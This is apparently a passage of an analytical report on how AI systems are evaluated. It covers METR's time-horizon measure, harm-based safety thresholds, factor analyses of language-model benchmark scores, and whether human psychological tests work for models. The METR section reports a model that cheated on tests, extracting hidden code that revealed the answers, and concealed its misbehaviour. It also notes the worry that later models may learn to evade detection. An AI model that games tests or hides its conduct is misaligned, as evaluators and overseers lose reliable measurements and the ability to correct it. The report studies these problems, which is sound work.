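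Developers could object that they need quick benchmarks that predict useful results, not a statement of theory. Jo and Wilson accept this use of benchmarks, but note that people often reuse the scores later in claims about progress or safety. A short card seems worth the effort to prevent some of that confusion.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the tasks they can complete rather than by their intelligence. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the system itself takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

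METR's measure is easy to understand and relates directly to paid work. It resembles the plot of success against difficulty that Dhar and colleagues recommend, with human working time as the difficulty scale. METR still has to assume that tasks which take people longer are generally harder for AI, and to decide what counts as completing a task.

That decision mattered a lot for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave METR to test in 2026. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

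| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates differ so much because the success rate depends on how cheating is scored. A model that solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three has a success rate of 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the cheated attempts are discarded. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks could be longer than the horizon, shorter than it or exactly at it, depending on the scoring.

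METR also has little data on very long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer. METR does not consider any of the three estimates for Sol robust.

The right way to count cheating depends on the claim. A company that wants working software should count it as failure, because the software may not work. Someone who wants to know whether a model can break through restrictions should count it as evidence that the model can. None of the three methods shows whether Sol could have solved the tasks honestly. METR avoided the word "intelligence" but still had to decide what its score should mean, which is the first question on Jo and Wilson's card.

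### Thresholds based on harm

Developers' safety frameworks start from possible harm. A developer describes a disaster, works out what capabilities an AI system would need to cause it or make it much more likely, and sets a threshold at those capabilities. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back. The model's intelligence matters only if it affects what the model can do.

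METR uses time horizons as part of the evidence for such judgments. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement over its predecessor with respect to two dangers: the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and operates outside human control.

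METR had to judge whether Sol reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It concluded that Sol did not, and that Sol would not make it possible to fully automate AI research. Since the time horizon was unreliable, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. This is a sensible use of the evidence, but it is an inference about an ability that nobody measured directly. METR also says the public should not treat its evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI reviewed the report and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

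A harm threshold therefore also needs a theory of how an ability would lead to harm. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading companies partly on whether empirical evidence supports these causal pathways and whether the thresholds include an adequate safety margin. A margin is especially useful when a test can be as far off as METR's was.

Harm thresholds are also hard to validate, because evaluators cannot wait for a series of AI disasters to learn which tests predict them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to safety evaluations but leaves out criterion validity, the comparison with an accepted standard, because no such standard exists for the constructs it considers. Since evaluators cannot check predictions of these harms against outcomes, they still have to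 rely on constructs, and they need other evidence that a test measures what it should.

Harm also depends on what a system tends to do, which a list of abilities can miss. METR found that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR warns that a later model that appeared to behave much better might only have learned to avoid detection.

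### Why evaluators may still need constructs

Defenders of ability testing can reply that task results alone give no basis for predicting performance on a different task. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 11 hours on software, and a tax adviser wants to know whether it can do accounting work that takes a person 11 hours. To answer, the evaluator would have to identify what programming and accounting both require, perhaps keeping track of many rules at once. That shared requirement is a construct, even if the evaluator doesn't call it one.

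Testing more tasks helps only if the accounting work comes from the same distribution as the tests, an assumption Dhar and colleagues make in their mathematics. Salaudeen and colleagues raise the same problem, saying that there is still no explicit map of how AI constructs relate to each other and to test results. Without one, they say, an evaluator might wrongly assume that a model that reasons well in physics also reasons well in psychology. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) finds that AI researchers often go from a vague concept to a test without first specifying what the concept means.

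Supporters of task-based evaluation can answer that prediction often works without an explanation. An insurer can use a driver's age to set prices without a theory of driving ability, as long as it keeps comparing the prices with actual accidents. An evaluator could check whether software scores predict accounting results and repeat the comparison for each new model. This works well when outcomes arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm. The method is poorly suited to a general-purpose assistant with thousands of uses, because each use needs its own comparison, and it cannot help with a use that nobody has tried.

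To predict how models will perform in such uses, evaluators can define a narrow construct, such as the ability to follow many rules at once, without a full theory of intelligence. They can then test it with both software and accounting tasks. If models that follow many rules well in one kind of work do badly in the other, the construct does not justify using software scores to choose an accounting system.

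## Whether AI systems show the human structure of abilities

Psychologists use factor analysis to find out which tasks draw on the same ability in people. Researchers can do the same for AI systems, with language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

If AI systems share the human structure, their scores should show a positive manifold and fall into the groups in the middle layer of CHC theory. Several studies have found a positive manifold in language models. None has found the middle layer, but none has tested much of it.

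### Three factors in 29 models

The first factor analysis of language models was *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023). Ryan Burnell later led Google DeepMind's work on cognitive faculties, and his co-authors included Hernández-Orallo and Andrew Conway, who co-developed process overlap theory. The study used results for 29 models on about 30 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The models came out between June 2021 and January 2023 and had between 410 million and 530 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

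The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Burnell and his co-authors had no theory of how the abilities would be arranged, so they first worked out how many factors best explained the data. They settled on three, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. The reasoning factor included GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems.

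These groups differ from CHC's. According to Kearns, the comprehension factor covered factual knowledge, summarising news, common-sense questions and some deductive puzzles, which CHC would divide among at least three broad abilities. The three factors also fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is the usual minimum. The researchers had expected this with so few models, and they ran a second, Bayesian analysis as a check because the standard method needs larger samples. The study is best read as a first attempt. It also found that the comprehension factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, a result that turned out to matter later.

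### A CHC model that failed

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample and tested a theory. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. They chose 12 tests, three for each of four broad abilities in CHC: fluid reasoning, domain-specific knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge.

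All 66 correlations were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for varied tests given to people. Ilić and Gignac then fitted the higher-order model that CHC predicts, with a general factor above the four broad abilities.

This model failed because its estimates of residual variance were negative for two of the four abilities. The residual variance is the part of an ability's variance that the general factor does not explain. A variance is an average of squared numbers, so it cannot be negative, and a negative estimate usually means that the model is wrong for the data.

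Such estimates arise when tests of different abilities correlate too highly. If an ability has a loading of $d$ on the general factor, the general factor explains $d^2$ of its variance and leaves $1-d^2$ unexplained. A loading of 0.9 leaves 19% unexplained. But if only a loading of 1.05 can reproduce the correlations, the unexplained share is 1 − 1.1025, or about −10%.

In the correlations that Ilić and Gignac published, the three fluid tests correlated on average 0.55 with each other but 0.74 with the three knowledge tests, which correlated 0.98 with each other. If fluid and knowledge tests measure two separate abilities, and the tests of each ability have equal loadings, the average correlation between the two sets can be at most √(0.55 × 0.98) ≈ 0.73, which requires the abilities to correlate perfectly. The fluid tests therefore had at least as much in common with the knowledge tests as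 they would if both sets measured a single ability.

Much of the trouble came from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Ilić and Gignac had classed it as a test of fluid reasoning, but it correlated only 0.45 with the elementary mathematics questions they had put in the same group. It correlated 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had classed as a reading test.

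The failure may therefore have more to do with how Ilić and Gignac sorted the tests than with the models. The other two fluid tests were both mathematics problems, and they put some questions from the same elementary mathematics test in the fluid group and others in the quantitative group. They themselves call their fluid tests acceptable at best. Studies of people have also produced negative variances, often for fluid ability. So the result does not support the four CHC abilities, but it also does not show that language models lack a separate fluid ability.

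### The model that replaced it

Ilić and Gignac then looked for a structure that did fit. A single factor fitted poorly. Two factors fitted little better, and HellaSwag had a loading of 1.07 on one of them, a sign of an unstable solution. They settled on a bifactor model, with a general factor for all 12 tests and a smaller factor for the knowledge and reading tests. They also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate for reasons outside the factors, including the European and American history tests, which correlated 0.97.

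In this bifactor model, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. A set of advanced mathematics questions had the highest loading on the factor, at 0.96. The model fits well on most measures, but Ilić and Gignac found it by searching the same data they used to test it, and bifactor models are flexible. It still needs to be tested on AI systems whose scores were not used in the search.

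The tests explain part of the difference between models and people. The median test had 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, so the scores contained little random error. On the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The battery was also narrow, using only text and including no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Even in people, the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. Allowing for test length and the narrow battery brings the models' correlations close to the human ones, though they are probably still a little higher.

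Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, a distinction Gignac and Szodorai had drawn earlier.

### One factor in 156 models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even stronger general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. The factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

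Haznitrama and colleagues infer that many current benchmarks measure the same thing. They wanted tests of more specific abilities, so they built a benchmark, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use with people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which figure completes a grid. The spatial working memory test involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that cannot contain one. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, the test-taker must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. Ten models took versions of these tests in text and images.

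The average NeuroCognition score correlated 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, which suggests that its three tests don't measure something quite separate. The exception was the image version of Raven's matrices, which correlated only 0.09 with that average but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 across six models. Haznitrama and colleagues think it measures a kind of abstract visual reasoning that most benchmarks don't.

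That would be a clear departure from the human structure, because fluid ability, which Raven's matrices are meant to test, is the broad ability closest to g in people. But ten models are too few to establish it, since a correlation of 0.09 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The correlation of 0.87 from six models is compatible with a true value as low as 0.2. The factor analysis of 156 models did not include the three new tests, so it cannot show whether those tests would form factors of their own.

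### Two generations of models

A sample that mixes old and new models can produce a general factor by itself. Imagine four models with these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 20 | 30 |
| Old model B | 30 | 20 |
| New model C | 80 | 90 |
| New model D | 90 | 80 |

Both tests have a mean of 55. The products of the deviations from the mean add up to 3,500, and the squared deviations add up to 3,700 for each test, so the correlation is 3,500/3,700, or about 0.95. Within each generation, the correlation is −1, because the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. Someone could rely on the general factor to decide whether to replace an old model with a new one, but would be misled by it when choosing between C and D.

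Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the general factor comes from progress of this kind. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though 58% of the scores were missing. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. Unlike factor analysis, this method includes variance that is specific to one test or due to error, so its percentages tend to be higher and are not directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 65.6%.

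For the 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then estimated the upward trend in scores on each benchmark over time and kept only how far each model was above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and all ten correlations remained positive.

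The same correction would turn the 0.95 in the example into −1, so real models are very different from the imaginary ones. Progress over time makes the general factor look stronger than it is, but does not explain most of the factor in this sample.

### The decline after early 2024

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately. This avoids most of the problem with progress in every period but the first, which lasted four years. The table shows his results for four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

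| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers took much the same approach until early 2024, training larger models on more text, and then began to specialise. The last period includes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. If he is right, one general score described the models of 2023 better than those that followed.

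The figure of 64% is very weak evidence for this. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average, because chance correlations are large in such small samples. The result is compatible with either no general factor or a substantial one. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for a statistical test and describes the second factor he sees there as suggestive. When all the models are pooled, the first component on these four benchmarks always accounts for more than 90% of the variance.

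The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on samples of eight and seven models. Krakauer attributes a similar fall on five benchmarks to real differences in how the models were built, but the tests could also have caused it. He notes elsewhere that a benchmark stops being informative once the best models approach a perfect score. If every new model scores between 92% and 96% on GSM8K, chance largely determines their order, and the correlations with other tests fall even if general ability matters as much as before.

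Krakauer also looks for trade-offs between abilities. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, he finds that seven of the ten correlations among the remainders are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models improve at one thing at the expense of another. But the method almost guarantees this result. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. A model that is above expectation on one benchmark must therefore be below it on others. When five equally variable remainders always sum to zero, their average correlation is exactly −0.25. Krakauer's correlations after removing the time trend don't have this problem, and they show no trade-offs.

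### Whether the general factor is model size

Kearns thinks the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. The evidence comes from 4,395 models on a later version of the leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac used. The models were scored on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which earlier models had done worse than the average person. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. Model size predicted 47% of the differences between models on this factor, although size was not used in the factor analysis.

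Kearns therefore built a model that includes size explicitly. Write $n_j$ for the number of parameters in language model $j$. Its level on capability $k$ is

$$f_{kj}=w_k\log n_j+\varepsilon_{kj},$$

where $w_k$ is how strongly size affects that capability, and $\varepsilon_{kj}$ is the part that size does not explain. The capabilities then determine the score on each task through an S-shaped curve, which starts at the level of random guessing and flattens out near 100%. Ordinary factor analysis assumes a straight line instead.

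With both changes, no factor dominated. The three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion, and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is also best explained by size.

Another result in the same thesis undermines this conclusion. Kearns also fitted the S-shaped curve without size, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as before. So the curve removed the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. Size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity but made other measures of fit slightly worse.

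The lack of a dominant factor also doesn't rule out a general factor, because Kearns's factors can correlate with each other. The earlier example of two verbal and two spatial tests showed that two correlated factors can describe the same scores as a general factor with two smaller ones. The average correlation between tasks, a simpler measure, is more informative. It fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted each task's scores for model size. Size therefore explains part of the positive manifold, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the whole positive manifold in people.

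Ilić and Gignac's results also suggest that model size plays a partial role. Scores on their general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters, rising steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Researchers also disagree about what it would mean if model size did explain the general factor. Kearns treats size as a design choice and says a factor that tracks it is not a capability. Ilić and Gignac see size as a possible source of general ability, comparing it to the density of neurons in animals' brains. Their view has some experimental support. They cite a study of Google's PaLM 2 in which performance on 27 benchmarks improved as the number of parameters increased from 3.86 billion to 16.1 billion, though not in a straight line on every test. Because the study varied size directly, which psychologists cannot do with human brains, it is better evidence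 of a common cause than correlations alone.

A common cause such as model size need not be a general ability, however. A larger model may have room for more separate skills, in which case Godfrey Thomson's theory would describe it better than Charles Spearman's. The general factor may also be less useful to a buyer choosing between two models of the same size, because any part of it that comes from size is the same for both.

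### Shared training data and near-copies

Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores correlate without any shared mechanism. If one developer collects twice as much text as another, the larger collection will probably contain more law, medicine and history, so its model will score higher in all three subjects. A person who spends a year studying law does not learn medicine at the same time. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and a developer who prepares a model for all of them will raise all of its scores.

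Near-copies cause a different problem. Many models on public leaderboards are existing models that somebody has trained a little further or merged with others. A hundred versions of one weak model and a hundred versions of one strong model would count as 200 models but provide little more information than two. Any two points lie on a straight line, so if the strong model were better at everything, all the correlations between test scores would be close to 1.

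Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of their models to limit the number of closely related ones, and the results were much the same with 2,415, 1,599 or 591 models. This is reassuring, but the final filter relied on the models' names and parameter counts, so it would keep two versions of the same original model if their names were different enough. The median model had 7.24 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of Mistral 7B, a popular starting point for such versions, so many closely related models may have remained. Kearns dropped models only if they had missing results.

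No study has controlled for release date, size and shared origins at once. Krakauer removed the trend over time but knew the parameter counts of only 13 of his 39 models. Kearns adjusted for size but not for release date or shared origins. The ideal sample would be many models of similar age and size that different developers trained from scratch, but there may not be enough of them. Krakauer covered nearly seven years of major releases and found only 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks.

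### Groups that change from study to study

The evidence for broad abilities is much weaker than the evidence for a general factor, because different analyses group the tests differently. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, for example, GSM8K belongs with MATH in the reasoning factor. In Ilić and Gignac's final model, GSM8K belongs to no group and reflects only the general factor. In Krakauer's analysis, after the first component is removed, GSM8K groups with programming and MATH groups with graduate-level science questions.

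The groups can also change within a study. Krakauer found that the remainders for MATH and the science questions had a correlation of 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.13 among models from the next six months. Each figure comes from only seven models, so both the change and the original group could be due to chance.

Kearns's three main factors look more like levels of difficulty than human abilities. The first includes counting objects, working out dates and recommending films, and performance on it improves even in fairly small models. The second includes detecting sarcasm and following logical arguments. The third appears mostly in the largest models and includes tasks that require keeping track of many changes, such as people repeatedly swapping objects. Groups like these can arise whatever the tasks are about. If only the largest models do better than guessing on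 two hard tasks, their scores on those tasks will correlate even if one is about logic and the other is about cooking.

The studies tested too few abilities to rule out a human-like middle layer of broad abilities. Ilić and Gignac tried to measure four of CHC's broad abilities, one of them with doubtful tests, and nobody has yet included enough tests of vision, hearing, memory and speed in a large factor analysis of AI systems. For now, these results give some support to using an average of text benchmarks as a rough summary of a model, but not to Hendrycks and colleagues' grouping of tasks into ten domains, which still depends on evidence from people. Evaluators who use those domains should also publish the score for each task, so that others can regroup the tasks if AI systems turn out to have a different structure.

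## Whether a human test measures the same thing in an AI system

Hendrycks and colleagues give a model points for reasoning if it matches the top 10% of people on figure puzzles, and Google DeepMind wants to rank models against a sample of adults. Anyone who reads these results as comparisons of ability assumes that the test relates to the ability in the same way in people and machines. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance and check for it when, for example, people take a test in two languages. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, Google DeepMind researcher Laura Weidinger warns that human psychology tests depend on many assumptions that may not hold for language models.

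### Three levels of invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the score on item $i$ of a test as

$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\xi$ is the construct, $\lambda_i$ is the item's loading and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. The intercept, $\alpha_i$, is the expected score of a test-taker whose level on the construct is zero. This is the one-factor model from the vocabulary example with an intercept added, because two groups can differ in it. The more of the model the groups share, the more an evaluator can compare.

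| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What an evaluator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The factors, and which tests belong to each | How the abilities are arranged, but no scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences within each group, such as how much a test-taker improved |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Levels of ability, such as whether a model reasons better than the average adult |

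Suppose people's scores on a reasoning test follow the rule score = 10 + 2 × ability, while machines' scores follow score = 16 + 2 × ability, perhaps because the training data included many similar questions. A score of 20 then means an ability of 5 in a person and 2 in a machine. Improvements are still comparable, since a rise from 20 to 24 means two more units of ability in either. If the machines' loading (the number multiplying ability) were 0.5 instead of 2, the same rise would mean eight more units of ability in a machine, and the evaluator could not compare improvements in score directly either.

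An evaluator can't detect the machines' extra six points from one test. If the human rule above holds for three tests of the same ability, and machines average 20 on the first and 14 on the other two, the evaluator might conclude that the machines' ability is 2 and that the first test is six points too easy for them. But their ability could also be 5, with the other two tests six points too hard, so the evaluator has to decide which tests to trust. If all three tests were six points too easy for machines, the averages would be the same as if machines had three more units of ability, and nobody could distinguish the two cases from the scores. Training on test material could make all the tests too easy for language models in this way.

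### The argument for tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues see two separate problems with giving human tests to language models. Psychologists calibrated the items on people, so the loadings and intercepts may be wrong for machines. The construct may also not exist in machines, or may take a different form. Sühr and colleagues compare such testing to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. They therefore want researchers to stop using human tests to measure traits in AI, and to develop tests for constructs that distinguish AI systems from each other.

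In one demonstration, GPT-4 took a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the test-taker is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so that trait explained 36% of the variance in their answers. In GPT-4's answers, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance, and the item's loading on neuroticism was almost the same, at 0.24.

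The human loadings describe differences between 470 people, while GPT-4's describe differences between repeated answers from one model. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, the answers might not show the structure found across people either, because they would vary mostly with mood and attention. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time on 18 items, which Sühr and colleagues had to leave out. They accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that assigning the model different personas did not produce invariance either. Their result is a good reason not to assume that the questionnaire works for GPT-4, but it is weak evidence about how one model differs from another.

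A sample of many models would be better, but researchers do not agree on what would make it representative, since public leaderboards include many nearly identical models. Tests made for AI would face the same problem, although their designers could experiment on the models, for example by training two of them on the same material before comparing them.

### Questionnaires that models answer inconsistently

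Personality questionnaires usually include reversed items, such as "I am quiet" alongside "I am talkative". Someone who answers 4 out of 5 to both contradicts themselves. Scoring converts the 4 for "I am quiet" into a 2, so the average is 3, which suggests ordinary sociability. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have found these contradictory answers in models trained to follow instructions. Human averages on one such questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that gives the same answer to every item can score close to the human averages.

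For *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then reversed the order of the answer options, which has little effect on people. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its original answer on only 19% of the sexism items, about the rate expected from random answers. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 28% of the racism items. Rewording the items had less effect, and most models were about as consistent as people with rewording.

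Across models, some questionnaire scores were related as theory predicts, such as those for sexism and racism, which had a correlation of 0.47. But models that scored higher on sexism or racism tended to show less of that bias in practical tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low on sexism but wrote reference letters for women that emphasized their warmth and generosity. Models can therefore reproduce part of a construct's nomological network without behaving as the construct would predict. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women may trigger a model's safety training when a request for a letter does not. They used only one practical task for each construct, and another task might have given a different result.

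Jung and colleagues cite a positive result from Serapio-García and others, who found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. However, the study created its sample by giving each model many personas.

Models' self-reports can disagree with their behaviour even when a questionnaire asks about typical AI behaviour rather than human constructs. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items on behaviour such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five consistent factors. Contreras then had 151 people rate what the models wrote in response to ordinary prompts. Across the five factors, the models' self-reports correlated only 0.09 on average with these ratings. For caution, the factor people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Llama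 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less cautious than average, while the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

This result suggests that much of the problem comes from asking models to describe themselves. It also shows that writing a test for AI is not enough, which is compatible with the position of Sühr and colleagues, who also want new tests checked against evidence. Scores on tests made for AI can also depend on the wording. In Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues' *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, changing the role or topic moved models' scores by more than 20% of the scale, although the models' ranking stayed roughly the same.

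Nearly all this evidence comes from tests of personality and attitudes, where no answer is correct and the test-taker only has to choose one. This evidence cannot show that ability tests fail in the same way, because a model has to solve a problem to get it right other than by luck or memory. Some of the faults also affect multiple-choice ability tests, however. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which LLaMA-30B chose option A 34.6% of the time and option D 15.8% of the time on 1,000 questions, with correct answers balanced across four options. This preference for A makes questions whose correct answer is A easier for that model than they should be.

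### Memory tests with the answers in view

In a digit-span test, a person sees or hears a list of digits and repeats it once the digits are gone. The length of the longest list they can repeat is a common measure of working memory. A language model receives the digits as text in its context window and can refer back to them while it answers, so repeating nine digits only requires copying them.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared their scores with published human results. The models repeated 75% of nine-digit lists correctly, compared with 33% for people. But they correctly reversed only 61% of three-digit lists, compared with 96% for people. An evaluator using the human scoring would conclude from the first result that the models had excellent memories and from the second that they had very poor ones.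 Hou and colleagues say neither result estimates memory capacity, because the digits stay visible to the models.

Other tasks also measured something different in models than in people. In a list-learning test, people recalled 7.2 of 16 words on the first attempt and improved by about 1.5 words with each repetition. Models recalled 13.5 on the first attempt and did not improve, so the test did not measure their learning. In a test of how well people know when they are right, the test-taker bets one or two sweets on each answer. The model Gemma3 27B was right 87% of the time but always bet one sweet. When Hou and colleagues labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, so their bets mostly measured a preference for a letter.

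Even when models can report their confidence, whether they seem to judge their own accuracy better or worse than people do depends on how their confidence is measured. Hou and colleagues measured the chance that a correct answer receives more confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. People scored 0.71. In 41 models that allowed a comparison, stated confidence scored 0.57, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 0.76.

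Hou and colleagues also came closest to testing invariance on abilities, by comparing how the tasks correlate in people and in models. Digit span and the n-back task (spotting when a letter repeats one from two or three steps earlier) are both classed as working memory tasks. They correlated 0.32 in a group of 345 people but only 0.08 in the models. Among the five tasks those people had taken, pairs meant to measure the same ability correlated more strongly than other pairs by 0.16 in people, but no more strongly in models. The difference between people and models was 0.18, with a plausible range of −0.10 to 0.37, so even the first level of invariance remains undecided. No study seems to have given the same ability items to large samples of both people and models and compared their loadings and intercepts.

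The models also ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, and none was a closed commercial model. In the Stroop task, which requires naming a colour while ignoring a word, a conflicting word raised the models' error rate by 37 percentage points and people's by 5. Most of the difference between models and people disappeared among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. Some differences in how tests work for people and models may therefore apply only to small models.

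### Matrices and analogies

Taylor Webb and colleagues rewrote Raven's matrices with digits instead of figures so that language models could read them. According to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), models could consistently select the correct completion, and the text version arguably keeps the relations that make the puzzles hard. The text version may still leave out something important, since the earlier study of ten models found that scores on an image version hardly correlated with ordinary benchmarks.

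Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested whether the puzzles worked the same way for models and people. They moved the blank from its usual place in the bottom-right corner of the grid, which does not change the rule. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that this made little difference to people, but GPT models struggled. The models also did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order. If abc becomes abd, then ijk becomes ijl in the usual alphabet, but in a shuffled alphabet the answer depends on the new order. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes a comparison in which 136 people did significantly better than GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

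These results come closer to testing invariance than a comparison of average scores does. If two test-takers have the same reasoning ability, altering the puzzles should change the difficulty by about the same amount for both. If the altered puzzles are much harder only for the machine, then the originals were easier for it for some reason other than reasoning ability, such as practice on similar grids. A score on the original puzzles alone would therefore overstate its ability. But the models in that comparison date from 2020 to 2023, and the ARC-AGI results suggest that newer systems handle unfamiliar rules much better. New experiments are needed to find out whether their performance still depends on the position of a blank.

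*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* recommends comparing humans and AI systems on error patterns and response times, as well as accuracy, as problems become more complex. Similar errors would be better evidence than similar total scores that a test works the same way in both.

### IQ scores for 18 models

A 2025 study led from the University of California, Irvine, gave 18 models a set of IQ tests with 14 sections (Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues, *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*). The leading models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly and 53% of the numerical ones. No model scored above 20% on missing-number puzzles.

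An IQ score describes a person's position among other people, and about 5% of people score above 125. A test's norms convert the number of correct answers into an IQ, and this conversion is valid for people because the norms come from people. Treating a model's IQ as a measure of its intelligence requires scalar invariance, meaning that a model and a person with the same ability would be expected to get the same score. Nobody has shown this for the test described in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026). Petrova reports that the test dates from 1996 and that people can score it themselves, so the questions or close copies may well have been in the training data.

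Some people also have gaps as large as the one between 125 and 103. If the two scores correlated at 0.6 in people, as broad abilities do, about one person in 20 would have a verbal score at least 22 points higher than the other. The failures on particular sections are better evidence that the test works differently in models. Petrova reports that every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden in a larger figure, which would be very surprising in a person with average visual ability. The three modes of Microsoft's Bing Chat used the same model with different hidden instructions and also received different scores, so an IQ estimate applies to a model under particular instructions.

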